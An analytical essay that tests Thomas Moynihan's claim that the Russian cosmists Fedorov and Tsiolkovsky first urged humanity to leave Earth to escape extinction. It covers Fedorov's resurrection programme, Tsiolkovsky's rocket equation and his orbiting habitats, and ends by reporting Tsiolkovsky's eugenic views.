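# Thomas Moynihan on Russian cosmism and leaving Earth to avoid extinction

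## How extinction became a problem that leaving Earth could solve

Russian cosmism is the name later writers gave to a loose group of Russian thinkers who believed humanity should master nature and settle the cosmos. The two best known are Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian philosopher, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a self-taught scientist who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan credits the pair with the first calls to save humanity from extinction by leaving Earth. He makes this claim briefly, within a much longer history of how people came to think that humanity could disappear for good. The claim is hard to judge without that history, because for most of the past hardly anyone would have seen extinction as a danger to escape.

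Moynihan took his doctorate at Oriel College, Oxford. His Big Think author profile, *Thomas Moynihan*, lists him as a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and Moynihan shortens it to X-risk, which is also the title of his main book, published in 2020. In *X-Risk*, Moynihan argues that the idea is modern, that Enlightenment science and philosophy made it possible, and that it is not a secular remake of religious prophecy. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of the book, Harper (2021) saw a darker history behind ideas about extinction and how to prevent it.

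This account is based on shorter texts in which Moynihan retells the story. He sketched it in a 2019 essay for The Conversation, drawing on his doctoral research. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) presents it as a timeline adapted from the book. *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (Moynihan, 2026) discusses the underlying ideas at much greater length.

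### Why there was nothing to secure

Ancient writers imagined the destruction of humanity, but they did not think it could be permanent. Plato wrote that it had happened often and would happen again. This view rested on the principle of plenitude, the old assumption that whatever can exist will exist, which implied that anything lost would eventually return.

Moynihan traces the assumption to Aristotle's definition of possibility. Aristotle defined the impossible as what never happens, the necessary as what always happens, and the possible as what sometimes happens, so anything possible must occur at some time. If the past also had no beginning, then everything possible has already happened. Aristotle concluded that people had developed the arts and sciences, lost them and developed them again infinitely often. By the same reasoning, human beings are possible, so if fire or flood kills all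 of them, others will eventually appear.

In a fragment of 1715, the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz used arithmetic to argue that history would repeat itself, given unlimited time. He supposed that a book of 100 million letters is long enough to record one year of the Earth's public history. With an alphabet of *k* letters, there are at most *k*^100,000,000 such books. That number is enormous but finite, so the possible years must eventually run out and start to repeat. Leibniz inferred that the monarchs of his day would return, and that he would again live in Hanover and write to the same friends.

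The counting argument proves less than he wanted. It guarantees that some year will repeat, but not that this one will, because a world that ended in an endless run of identical lifeless years would also satisfy it. Moynihan explains the difference with two terms from physics. An ergodic system keeps returning to every state open to it, and believing in plenitude means assuming that the universe is ergodic. A non-ergodic system can fall into an absorbing state, which it never leaves, as a species does when it goes extinct.

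Anyone who did believe it had no reason to plan for securing humanity's future. Moynihan recounts in his essay that a British astronomer wrote in 1750 that the loss of our planet would matter as little as births and deaths do on Earth. The Earl of Shaftesbury had earlier compared the destruction of a planetary system to the pain of cutting new teeth.

This step of the argument has a weak spot. Plenitude makes extinction less troubling only for someone who just wants human beings to exist somewhere. Someone who cares about these particular people has every reason to save them, however many doubles they have on other worlds. This matters especially for Fedorov, whose Common Task, a programme for all humanity to unite in controlling nature and ending death, included resurrecting the dead, because a replacement humanity would not bring back anybody's father.

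Moynihan distinguishes extinction from the religious end of the world. In the apocalypse, a word that means "revelation", God sorts the good from the wicked and completes the moral order of the universe, and everything of value lives on in him or in the afterlife. Extinction removes the only beings known to care about right and wrong, and the physical universe carries on without them, as the forests and animals do after a plague kills humanity in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826). Nobody can escape a judgement that God has fixed, and according to Moynihan, most medieval believers actively wanted it to come. Extinction, by contrast, is only a possibility, so people might prevent it.

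### Four phases

Moynihan divides the history into four phases, each with its own view of what would follow if humanity perished.

| Phase | Years | If humanity perished |
|---|---|---|
| Indestructible value | Prehistory to 1600 | It would return in time |
| Cosmic nonchalance | 1600–1800 | Other planets would still have people like us |
| Cosmic loneliness | 1800–1950 | It might be gone for good, but the danger seemed remote |
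| Astronomical value | From about 1950 | It might be gone for good, and soon, with its whole future |

Theologians were the first to loosen the old definition of possibility. The Persian thinker al-Ghazālī, around 1100, and the Scottish friar Duns Scotus, around 1300, wanted to say that God could have made a quite different world, which required possibilities that never come true. But they still believed that God kept the total amount of good in creation constant, so the new logic did not yet imply that humanity was in danger.

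The shift to the second phase came with Copernicus and the telescope. Astronomers watched stars explode and accepted that suns and planets can perish. They also found themselves in a universe with room for any number of other Earths, and they filled it. Humanity's replacements, once expected at a later date, now lived elsewhere. Even Edmond Halley, who suspected that comets had wiped out earlier worlds, held that civilisation had always come back afterwards. (The essay is careless with dates here. It has Galileo making a remark in the 1660s and Halley in 1753, years after each man's death, which is a reason for some caution when the question is who came first.)

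Geology ended people's complacency about extinction. The deepest rocks held no fossils, which suggested that life had a beginning, and higher layers held the bones of animals that nobody could find alive. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. Georges Buffon, an older French naturalist, heated iron balls, timed how long they took to cool and scaled the result up to the size of the Earth. He estimated that the Earth was 74,832 years old and would freeze in another 93,291 years.

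The idea that the planet was dying did not by itself make extinction frightening. Buffon himself thought that if every living thing died at once, nature would produce life again on the same general plan. But his contemporary Baron d'Holbach argued in the 1770s that if the Earth were destroyed, the human species would disappear with it and never return. In 1859 Charles Darwin explained why a lost species could not reappear. A species exists only through an unbroken line of parents, and nothing can restart that line once it breaks.

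Urgency separates the third phase from the fourth. Nuclear weapons turned extinction from a speculation into a matter of policy. The first searches for alien signals, in the 1960s, found none. In the 1980s, scientists found evidence that an asteroid or comet had killed the dinosaurs, which suggested that dominant animals can die out through bad luck.

These boundaries are less sharp than they look in the table. In 1872, well into the years of "cosmic loneliness", the French socialist Louis-Auguste Blanqui told his readers that they had exact doubles on other worlds. As late as 1929, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist expected human development to continue on one Earth or another billions of years later. Moynihan concedes in his entry for 1918 that most people still expected humanlike beings to evolve again. So a Russian writing in the 1890s could have held the older view or the newer one, and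 we can't determine which from the date alone.

By then, though, the Earth had a deadline. Physicists believed that the sun shone by slowly collapsing under its own weight, and in 1892 the astronomer Robert Ball estimated that it had already spent about four-fifths of its energy. The worry had reached Russia. The Nation's *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia* quotes a despairing passage about a frozen Earth flying through the void among countless others like it, and presents Fedorov's theories as a promise to overcome the death of the individual, of humankind and of the planet. (Friedrich Engels, writing to Marx in 1869, simply refused to believe in the heat death, because his philosophy required an indestructible universe.)

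### The 1890s entry, and a prince who came earlier

According to Moynihan's timeline, Russian cosmism began in the 1890s with the first writings of Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky, who both realised that "the only route to long-term survival is leaving Earth". He describes their writings as the "first calls to escape X-risk by securing humanity's foothold in the wider cosmos". In the next entry, for 1895, Tsiolkovsky imagines a sphere around the sun to capture its energy.

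In those two sentences, Moynihan claims that both men wanted to leave Earth because they feared extinction, that leaving was the "only" remedy, and that they were the first to think so. This is his reading, in a vocabulary that dates from a century later. No one launched "Russian cosmism" under that name in the 1890s. The historian Asif Siddiqi is wary of the whole tradition. In *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (2016), he described a large body of writing in English, much of it popular, that credits Soviet achievements in space to this supposedly unique Russian philosophy.

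An earlier entry in the same timeline casts doubt on the claim to priority. Under 1844, Moynihan credits Prince Vladimir Odoevsky, a Russian writer of fantastic tales, with the first speculation on omnicide (human extinction by human action) and the first visions of an economy that moves off-world to stave off such an end.

That entry draws on two works. The 1844 story, *The Last Suicide*, is about omnicide. Moynihan retells it in another 2019 piece for The Conversation. Cities have merged into one that covers the planet, resources have run out, and a demagogue persuades the miserable survivors to pile up their weapons and blow up the Earth. The off-world economy comes from an unfinished novel, *The Year 4338*. SF Encyclopedia's *Odoevsky, Vladimir* dates its writing to 1837–1839 and its full publication to 1926. In the novel, a comet is about to hit the Earth, and Russian scientists are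 calmly preparing to stop it.

The passage about space in Odoevsky's *4338 AD* (the English translation's title) is only a few lines long and appears among his working notes. In it, people have found a way to the Moon, which is uninhabited and serves only as a source of raw materials. These materials save the Earth from perishing under the weight of its population. The trips are so dangerous that only soldiers attempt them, carrying gases to make air. *Greening the Heavens* (Moynihan, 2020) describes this as lunar farming, though the note mentions no farms.

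Odoevsky looked to space for a way to avert humanity's ruin half a century before Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky did. The French diplomat Benoît de Maillet had proposed a technical defence against catastrophe even earlier, when he suggested engineering the climate in the 1720s.

On the most defensible reading, Moynihan's claim is that Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky were the first to urge humanity to settle elsewhere so that it could survive the loss of Earth. This claim is narrower, but it does distinguish them from Odoevsky. In Odoevsky's notes, goods from the Moon keep the Earth going while people stay at home, so humanity would still die if the Earth were destroyed. A settlement would let humanity outlive the planet. Moynihan also writes of "calls", which are recommendations to real people, whereas Odoevsky was jotting down background for a novel.

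Even this is only the earliest case that one historian has found, and Moynihan limits his 2026 study to the Western scientific tradition. In the journal *Futures*, Moynihan (2021) more cautiously called Odoevsky's omnicide "very early", where the timeline has "first". The later pair may also have drawn on earlier work. According to e-flux, Fedorov and Odoevsky worked at the same Moscow library, and Fedorov almost certainly knew the published fragments of Odoevsky's novel. It is therefore plausible that Odoevsky influenced him, but this does not show that Fedorov ever saw the note about the Moon.

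### Good for the universe

In *Making history cosmic, making cosmic history*, a chapter in an Oxford volume on liberty beyond Earth, Moynihan (2022) asked where people got the idea that spreading life might be good for the cosmos at large. This idea is more ambitious than wanting humanity to survive in space purely for humanity's sake. According to the chapter's abstract, his answer is that people first had to believe the universe had a history, meaning that things can happen in it for the first time, losses can be final, and a missed opportunity may never return.

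The older picture of the universe blocked the idea that leaving Earth could solve extinction. In 1908 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius described a universe without beginning or end in which spores drift between worlds and life continues "undiminished" forever. Seeding a barren planet in that universe would not change the total amount of life, because on average another planet would be dying. Moynihan raises a second obstacle in his 2026 conclusion. If life could spread across the cosmos, it would already have done so in an infinite past, and we would be living among the results, but the galaxies look dead. A universe of limited age could explain this, since perhaps nobody has started spreading life yet. Spreading life would then add something that might otherwise never exist, and failing to spread it would waste a chance that no one else is bound to take.

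This argument works well logically, but its chronology fits the cosmists poorly. Georges Lemaître proposed an explosive origin for the universe in 1931, and strong evidence for it came only in 1964. Fedorov was long dead by 1931, and Tsiolkovsky died four years later. Yet Moynihan himself reports that Tsiolkovsky thought a universe with more life was more valuable than one with less.

Perhaps the thesis requires only the belief that most of space is lifeless and that people could change this, rather than belief in a cosmic beginning and end. Astronomers with large telescopes had been finding deep space mostly empty since about 1850. Or perhaps Tsiolkovsky reached the conclusion without the belief that was supposed to make it possible. Moynihan's 2026 study restates the thesis in full but mentions neither Russian, so the question has to be settled from their own writings.

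## Fedorov's Common Task and its place for space

Fedorov, the illegitimate son of a Russian prince, taught history and geography in provincial schools before he became a librarian. Lesourd (2021), in *Современный взгляд на личность и творчество Николая Фёдорова*, a Russian-language article on his personality and work, reports that he slept on a trunk without a pillow and lived on tea, black bread and dried fish, but adds that such stories make a scholar suspect hagiography. He completed only one long work, *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* (*The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship*), a reply to Dostoevsky, who had asked him for a full account of his ideas. Its subtitle presents it as a note from the unlearned to the learned, believers and unbelievers alike.

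Moynihan's timeline dates Fedorov's first writings to the 1890s, but he began writing earlier and his book was published later. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, he taught his ideas orally from 1851 and began to write them up at length in the second half of the 1870s. A passage in *The Question of Brotherhood* about Britain's hold on India carries the note "written in the summer of 1878". *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) dates the whole work from the 1870s to the 1890s.

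Fedorov published very little in his lifetime, often anonymously. After his death in 1903, two disciples published his papers in two volumes, in 1906 and 1913, under a title they chose, *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. According to e-flux, they printed fewer than 500 copies of the first volume, in what is now Almaty, Kazakhstan, and gave them away to interested readers. The early manuscripts strengthen Fedorov's claim to have been first, but it is odd to speak of a "call" in the 1890s, because hardly anyone outside his circle could have read it then.

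### From rainfall to resurrection

English readers know the programme mainly from *What Was Man Created For?*, a translation by Elisabeth Koutaissoff and Marilyn Minto. Fedorov begins with death, the one enemy that all people share. He attributed death to what he called blind nature, meaning forces that feed people one year and starve them the next. He didn't think nature was cruel, because it has no mind or purpose. Chepurin and Dubilet trace this starting point to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, which colonial rule and trade made far deadlier. Fedorov wanted people to stop fighting each other and begin "a struggle to the finish for union against death", a phrase quoted in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*.

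Fedorov thought the living owe this struggle to the dead, since everyone is a child of all the deceased fathers. He therefore disagreed with believers in progress, who could accept the suffering of earlier generations as the price of a better future. He thought such progress turned the old into a footstool for the young. "Progress is true hell", he wrote, in a passage that Chepurin and Dubilet quote, and the task was to lead its victims out. He thought that making only the living immortal would be one more betrayal, and that it was impossible unless the dead came back too.

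Russian has two words that English translates as "resurrection". *Voskresenie* is a rising that happens to the dead, while *voskreshenie* is a raising that somebody carries out. Medzibrodszky's thesis on Fedorov translates them as passive and active resurrection. Fedorov built his philosophy on active resurrection. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov regarded Christ's own resurrection as beyond human reach or understanding, but took the raising of Lazarus as an example for people to follow.

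Fedorov wanted to bring natural forces under conscious human control, starting with the weather and extending to the movements of planets. He called this the regulation of nature. Experimenters in Europe were then firing cannons at the sky to make it rain, without success. *In the Absence of God's Plan* (Restaneo, 2025) explains that these failed experiments impressed Fedorov so much because they used a weapon to bring life, and because controlling the weather on a useful scale would require many nations to work together, which would make them feel like kin. Armies would keep their guns and conscripts but use them against drought. In *The Question of Brotherhood*, Fedorov calls this universal rearmament and argues that nothing else can remove the causes of war.

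For the much larger later stages, Fedorov proposed a worldwide communication system that would draw on the forces behind storms and hurricanes, because coal and peat could never supply enough energy. People would then take control of the planet's motion. He reached this idea through farming and Copernicus. Country people had once believed that they took part in the sun's return each spring, but Copernicus showed that it is the Earth that moves. Fedorov argued that people should therefore give up their imaginary steering of the sun and learn to steer the Earth, and that the renewal of spring would then become an actual raising of the dead.

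In a passage Restaneo quotes, Fedorov says mankind should be the crew of "our earthly ship", not an idle passenger. He admits that nobody yet knows whether light, heat or electricity drives the ship. He also speculated that giant cones on the Earth's surface might let people control its electromagnetic field and so turn the planet into a spacecraft.

Fedorov's method for raising the dead relied on the conservation of matter, by which every particle of a dead body still exists somewhere. He reasoned that if people knew the world down to its smallest particles, they could work out which ones had once belonged together and reassemble them. He told his readers that the organism is a machine and wrote, in a line Lesourd quotes, that consciousness would return to the machine once it was put together.

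The theologian Sergei Bulgakov attacked this step in 1917. If a person is only matter in a certain arrangement, he argued, then the rebuilt body is a double of the dead father, however exact, and the thought of embracing it is horrible. If a person has an immortal soul, as Fedorov believed, then no laboratory could reunite it with a body, because that takes an act of the soul or of God. The first half of this dilemma is a serious problem for Fedorov, because if Bulgakov is right, his science could produce only replacements. A defender could answer that the same particles in the same order are the same person, but bodies constantly exchange matter, so some particles must have belonged to more than one ancestor.

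### Why go to other planets?

Commentators most often explain Fedorov's interest in space by the need for room. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* summarises his aim as "a heaven to be shared by all who ever lived", and the Earth could not hold them all. An essay on the Russian space odyssey on the e-flux conversations site says that the idea of exploring space arose directly from this shortage, with other planets as places to resettle the fathers. Lesourd also connects the programme with Fedorov's fear that people were exhausting the Earth's resources.

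This motive applies only once the Common Task has largely succeeded. By then people no longer die and the dead are returning in their billions, so humanity's problem is overpopulation rather than extinction.

Sources also give purposes for space travel other than housing the resurrected. The Space Review says that Fedorov expected expeditions across the cosmos to help bring the dead back to life. A museum caption on Google Arts & Culture says that the reunited families were to spread "divine" life around the universe. That fits Fedorov's answer to the question in the translation's title. He wrote that humanity was created to take the place of the fallen angels, govern the universe for God and restore it to its condition before the Fall, so he saw a universe without human beings as still in need of repair.

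Moynihan's reading depends on a different motive, that the Earth and sun will not last, and Fedorov did connect the loss of the Earth with a future beyond it. In his main work he treats the dying of stars as a warning and sets it beside exhausted soils, felled forests, floods and droughts. He adds that a sudden catastrophe could strike the Earth before any slow decline finished it, and concludes that the Earth's fate should convince us that human activity must not stop at the limits of this planet.

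Leaving Earth was less important to Fedorov than the timeline suggests. His remedy for a failing planet was regulating nature, and leaving was only one part of that. People who could steer the Earth would not have to abandon it when the sun faded. They would need another source of heat, but that is a smaller problem than others he had already assumed people could solve.

Fedorov also had a strong reason to stay on Earth. He wrote that the soil is the dust of our ancestors and "the material of resurrection". He condemned landowners and industrialists for driving peasants off the land, which he called expatriation, because it cut children off from their fathers' remains. By his reasoning, colonists who saved themselves and left the dead in the ground would be guilty of the same thing on a much larger scale.

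Even if astronomers had promised Fedorov an eternal sun, he would still have needed the planets for his resurrected generations. If he had given up on raising the dead, his main remaining reason to settle space would have been the mortality of the Earth, and he would have been roughly the thinker Moynihan describes. I think survival was a condition of the task and never its aim. Extinction would still have been terrible on his premises, perhaps more so than on anyone else's, because only living people can carry out the work. If they all died, everyone who had ever lived would lose their chance of being resurrected by humans. But his concern there was for past generations, whereas longtermists would later focus on future ones.

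### A Last Judgement that people can prevent

For Moynihan, people can prevent extinction but not the apocalypse, whereas Fedorov thought they could prevent both. In his view, prophets denounce wrongdoing in order to change what happens next, so the prophecies of the world's destruction are conditional. He complained that scholars instead treat a prophet as someone who contemplates a fixed and fatal future. He wrote that it would be very bold to assume Christ would be sorry if the prophecies failed to come true. In *The Question of Brotherhood* he hopes the whole world may come to the truth and escape eternal punishment, and he expects nobody to object.

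For Fedorov, history could therefore end with people uniting to raise the dead themselves or, if they don't unite, with the Last Judgement. Restaneo finds the Russian word for predestination only once in *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, in a hostile remark about Calvinism. An ending that depends on what people do is much closer to Moynihan's idea of a risk than to the medieval longing for the end.

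Fedorov and Moynihan differ on what failure would mean. For Moynihan, extinction leaves behind an indifferent universe. For Fedorov, a humanity that fails still faces God, so the dead still rise, the outcome still has a moral meaning, and goodness survives in God, its source. Fedorov also has a guarantee that humanity can succeed, whereas nothing in a godless universe ensures that a dangerous problem has a solution. Restaneo points out that Fedorov kept Providence while rejecting predestination, because God gave humanity the task together with the ability to complete it. Fedorov reasons similarly about the end of the Earth, comparing humanity to a mechanic who has appeared just as the machine begins to break down. He calls it absurd to suppose that nature made both, and concludes that God is educating people through their own experience.

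More fundamentally, Fedorov rejected the separation of facts from values that, according to Moynihan, helped people to see extinction clearly. Moynihan gives Immanuel Kant an important place in his timeline, at 1781, for exposing how people let moral wishes distort their theories of the world. Wishing that valuable things couldn't be destroyed for ever doesn't make it true. Fedorov blamed Kant for separating theoretical reason from practical reason, which he thought left knowledge without a purpose.

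Bulgakov would have put Fedorov nearer to Moynihan's moderns. He complained that the Common Task reduced God to a commandment and a teaching example and left humanity to "make do with its own strengths". He also objected that it prolonged earthly life without end and had no place for an age beyond history. Both descriptions are partly true. Fedorov saw nature as blind and indifferent, as a modern physicist would, and he thought humans had to do all the work, but in a universe whose maker wants them to succeed. He could conclude that human action decides everything without first giving up the providential order, which is a problem for any history that says people had to give up that order before they could reach that conclusion.

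### Escaping the Earth, or taking it over

Benedict Singleton makes a very similar claim about Fedorov. In *Maximum Jailbreak*, a 2013 essay for e-flux, he finds in the Common Task "the first systematic program and rationale for permanent human settlement off-world". In his reading, Fedorov wants humanity to go to space because its growing numbers need room, and because freedom from death should include freedom from gravity. For Singleton, the cosmist impulse is to regard the Earth as a trap and to treat philosophy, economics and design as ways of getting out.

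He does mention asteroids and supervolcanoes, and the thought that another planet might be a good hedge against them. But he attributes that thought to environmentalists of his own day. So two writers agree that Fedorov came first and disagree about what he was first to say. Singleton's version is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on fear of extinction. It needs only a programme with permanent settlement in it and reasons for going, and Fedorov supplied both. (Singleton also draws a direct line from the book to Soviet rocketry through Tsiolkovsky, an influence that historians dispute.)

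The trap metaphor is Singleton's own contribution, and he says he isn't trying to restore an original Fedorov. He compares escape with the cunning of hunters and confidence tricksters, who study how a mechanism works and turn it to their advantage. He faults Fedorov for not applying this approach to human beings themselves. In Singleton's view, a prisoner who wants to get out has to regard himself as part of the mechanism, and a serious escape might change people beyond recognition. Fedorov could not have accepted that, since the fathers had to come back as themselves. The metaphor fits Fedorov's contempt for accepted limits, but an escaping prisoner leaves the jail behind, while Fedorov meant to keep the Earth, raise everyone buried in it and choose its course.

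## Tsiolkovsky's case for settling space

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was a provincial schoolteacher who spent 1873 to 1876 in Moscow as a teenager and later lived in the small towns of Borovsk and Kaluga. According to Siddiqi, his passion was designing a passenger airship. He was writing about space by 1883, earlier than the 1890s start in Moynihan's timeline. Tsiolkovsky's *Selected Works* (2006) begins with part of an 1883 manuscript called *Free Space*, and SF Encyclopedia's *Tsiolkovsky, Konstantin* dates his first Moon story to 1887. He published the mathematics of spaceflight in 1903. From 1914 he also published philosophical booklets, many at his own expense, that explain why people should go to space. His case for settling space is therefore spread across fiction, physics and metaphysics, and the parts do not always agree.

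### The sun will die, but not soon

The best early evidence for Moynihan's reading is in Tsiolkovsky's *Грёзы о Земле и небе* (*Dreams of Earth and Sky*), an 1895 book that mixes popular science with fiction. Its narrator visits the inhabitants of the asteroid belt, who live on sunlight alone. He tells them that mathematicians on Earth give the sun another ten million years or so, and asks whether they must die when it does. They answer that they would know the sun was dying thousands of years ahead and would fly to another, live there until it ran down, and move on again. The trip would take thousands of years at 100 kilometres per second, but they would carry stored solar energy and could sleep most of the way.

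By 1895 Tsiolkovsky had described a danger to everyone in a solar system and proposed migration as the remedy. But the asteroid-dwellers first answer that the mathematicians are wrong, and only then propose migration.

Tsiolkovsky accepted the usual theory that the sun shone by contracting. In a later chapter, he calculated that its contraction from a thin cloud to its present size had released enough energy for 12.5 million years of sunshine, and that shrinking to the density of the Earth would add 7.5 million more. He saw no reason for the contraction to stop there. The energy released is inversely proportional to the radius, so halving the sun's diameter would release as much again as all the earlier shrinking. He therefore hoped for hundreds of millions of years of sunshine. The asteroid-dwellers also expect dead stars to light up again, brighter than before. So in 1895 Tsiolkovsky thought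 the emergency was remote and probably temporary.

Tsiolkovsky's later writings are gloomier. Siddiqi finds that his reasons for leaving Earth in them include overpopulation, geological and cosmic threats, and the death of the sun. In his preface to Tsiolkovsky's collected science fiction, *The Path to the Stars* (1966), the astronomer V. G. Fesenkov reports that Tsiolkovsky expected the sun to start cooling perhaps within several million years, which would make migration necessary.

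Tsiolkovsky's other argument was that most of the sun's energy goes to waste. The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the sun's light, and nearly all the rest misses the other planets too. He worked out that the sun gives off more energy in one second than two billion people would get from their food in 25 million years. In the 1895 book he exclaimed that these riches slip past our hands. In a 1911 letter, quoted in his *Collected Works*, he wrote that mankind would leave the Earth "in pursuit of light and space".

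This argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, since people could settle space for its sunlight even if they faced no danger on Earth. It also shapes his novel *Beyond the Planet Earth*, in which an international group of scientists builds a spaceship, begins work on habitats in high orbit and explores the solar system with a view to colonising it. One chapter heading, "World Deserts Are Open for Humanity", seems to present settlement as an opportunity more than an escape.

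### From a jump to an equation

Gravity on the smallest asteroids is so weak that the asteroid-dwellers can leave with a good jump. To move about in empty space, they fire bullets from a chamber, and the recoil pushes the chamber the other way. They can also throw out a continuous stream of liquid, which is how a rocket works. For people on Earth, the difficulty was getting off the ground.

Tsiolkovsky (1903), in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, began by ruling out alternatives to the rocket. Balloons could not climb above the atmosphere. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could shoot a projectile 300 kilometres up, but everything inside the projectile would weigh 1,001 times as much as usual during the firing. A rocket burns its fuel gradually, so its passengers could survive the launch.

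He then calculated how fast a rocket could go. Suppose that it has mass *m* and throws a small amount of gas backwards. Momentum is conserved, so the rocket gains a little forward speed, and the same amount of gas gives a bigger push as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up all these small gains, with no gravity or air resistance, gives the rocket equation, here in its modern form:

Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

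Here Δv is the total change in the rocket's speed, and v_e is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket. m0 is the rocket's starting mass, including fuel, m1 is its mass once the fuel is gone, and ln is the natural logarithm.

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second and a mass ratio of 10 carries nine kilograms of fuel for every kilogram of everything else. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the rocket gains about 9.2 kilometres per second. A satellite in low orbit travels at just under 8 kilometres per second, which leaves some margin for losses to gravity and air resistance. Leaving the Earth for good takes about 11.2. Because speed grows only with the logarithm of the mass ratio, doubling the gain to 18.4 would require a mass ratio of 100, or 99 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram of everything else.

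Tsiolkovsky's own figures were more favourable. He proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and assumed that all the heat would become motion, which gave an exhaust speed of 5.7 kilometres per second. By these figures, a rocket carrying six times its empty weight in fuel could almost reach the speed needed to leave the Earth forever. He admitted that the exhaust speed was somewhat high and that the whole problem needed a thousand times more work than he had put in.

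The most important consequence for settlement is that only the ratio of the masses matters. Tsiolkovsky pointed out that a rocket of any size, with any number of passengers, can reach any given speed if its fuel increases in proportion. After 1903, people could calculate the fuel needed for emigration from the Earth, which until then had happened only in stories.

Reaching another star, however, would take an absurd amount of fuel. To get to the asteroid-dwellers' 100 kilometres per second with Tsiolkovsky's best exhaust speed, a rocket would need about 40 million kilograms of fuel for every kilogram of everything else, not counting the fuel to slow down. His calculation therefore supported settlements around the sun, which could outlast the Earth, but not the voyage that would let humanity outlast the sun. Tsiolkovsky hoped that chemists would discover lighter elements that released far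 more energy.

### Necklaces around the sun

Moynihan calls the sphere in his 1895 entry the first vision of a Dyson sphere, a structure that would harness all of the sun's energy. He says Tsiolkovsky wanted to restructure the solar system to secure human civilisation.

The chapters on the asteroid belt and on solar energy describe rings. The first is a swarm of dwellings and machines around an asteroid about six kilometres across. Most of the asteroid's people live in this ring, which they keep facing the sun. The ring is ten times as wide as the asteroid, so it catches 100 times as much light and supports about 800 million inhabitants.

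The asteroid-dwellers later take whole asteroids apart. They spread the material into a disc and then into a "necklace", a chain of villages without soil that forms a ring around the sun. Many asteroids have already become necklaces. Astronomers on Earth cannot see them because, even at a verst (about a kilometre) wide, they would look thinner than a cobweb.

A necklace of that width, facing the sun from twice the Earth's distance, would catch about one part in 560 million of the sun's light, roughly four times what the Earth gets. Tsiolkovsky discusses the sun's total output in the next chapters, where he calculates that it could pull the Earth apart in four days. He uses this to show how powerful sunlight is, and repeats that such feats are practically impossible except perhaps on small asteroids.

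The purpose also differs from the one Moynihan gives. The builders aren't human, and they want more sunlight because they live on it. An anonymous reviewer complained in 1895 that it was hard to tell where Tsiolkovsky was reasoning seriously and where he was fantasising or even joking, which is a good reason to be cautious about reading this as a proposal.

The English novelist Olaf Stapledon and the physicist Freeman Dyson usually get credit for the idea of enclosing a star. In *Star Maker* (1937), Stapledon imagined civilisations surrounding their stars with light traps. Dyson argued in 1960 that a growing civilisation might surround its star completely, and that astronomers could look for the waste heat. He later explained that he had meant a swarm of separate objects in their own orbits, since a solid shell would not hold together. Tsiolkovsky's necklaces resemble that swarm more than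 a shell. He gave an early, perhaps the earliest, description of artificial habitats orbiting the sun, but in these chapters they don't enclose it.

Moynihan's claim seems more accurate if given a later date. In *Cosmic Rocket Trains* (1929, quoted by Siddiqi), Tsiolkovsky wrote that conquering the solar system would bring two billion times as much energy as the Earth has, which is close to the sun's total output. He still doesn't mention a sphere, but he had the idea of using nearly all of the sun's light eight years before Stapledon's novel.

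### A universe already full of people

Moynihan places Tsiolkovsky in the phase of "cosmic loneliness", when people came to suspect that nobody elsewhere would replace humanity. Tsiolkovsky suspected nothing of the kind. In the 1895 book he asks whether one apple tree in an infinite orchard could be covered in apples while all the others had only leaves. He concludes that life is everywhere, in every stage of development, so that whatever humanity will become in millions of years already exists on some other planet. He even allows for creatures made of ether that live in empty space on the sun's rays. (The original chapter ends by pitying the Earth and praising the countless thrones of God in the heavens. The Soviet edition of 1960 left that out.)

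Tsiolkovsky's later philosophy made human extinction matter even less. In *Monism of the Universe* (1925), which Siddiqi calls the fullest published statement of it, he argued that all matter consists of living, indestructible atoms and that a person is a temporary arrangement of them. He believed that after a person dies, the atoms join other bodies and feel no time pass in between, so their existence seems to them one uninterrupted happy life. He called death an illusion of the weak human mind. Siddiqi thinks this belief explains why Tsiolkovsky showed so little sorrow when several of his children died young, two of them by suicide.

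If all this were true, the end of humanity would leave a universe full of wiser beings, and the atoms of the dead would eventually join them. This view is very close to the nonchalance that Moynihan attributes to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

Moynihan could answer that his phases describe the general drift of opinion, and that individuals may lag behind. That is reasonable, but he uses Tsiolkovsky as a landmark of the new phase, which is awkward if Tsiolkovsky belongs to the old one. He could also say that people can want their own species to survive in a crowded universe, just as the existence of other families is no reason to neglect one's own. This reply is better, and it supports the claim that Tsiolkovsky wanted humanity to outlive the Earth. But it doesn't support Moynihan's further statement that the cosmists made "clear the stakes of extinction", because for Tsiolkovsky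 the loss would have been local.

Tsiolkovsky's own doctrine weakens one argument a defender might make for higher stakes, which is that more settlements would give atoms more advanced bodies to live in, and therefore more happiness. If an atom notices nothing while it is part of a rock, it would feel no loss if it stayed there for a billion years after humanity had gone. An atom can suffer if it ends up in a miserable body, though, and Tsiolkovsky drew ugly conclusions from that.

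### Whose survival?

Tsiolkovsky began writing about breeding better people in *Grief and Genius* (1916), a booklet on how society could cultivate geniuses. His theory of "rational egoism" went much further. He reasoned that his atoms would one day belong to other creatures, so he had a selfish interest in making sure that no creature lived badly. He therefore advocated exterminating imperfect plants and animals. In a 1928 booklet he called for a "battle against the procreation of defective people and animals".

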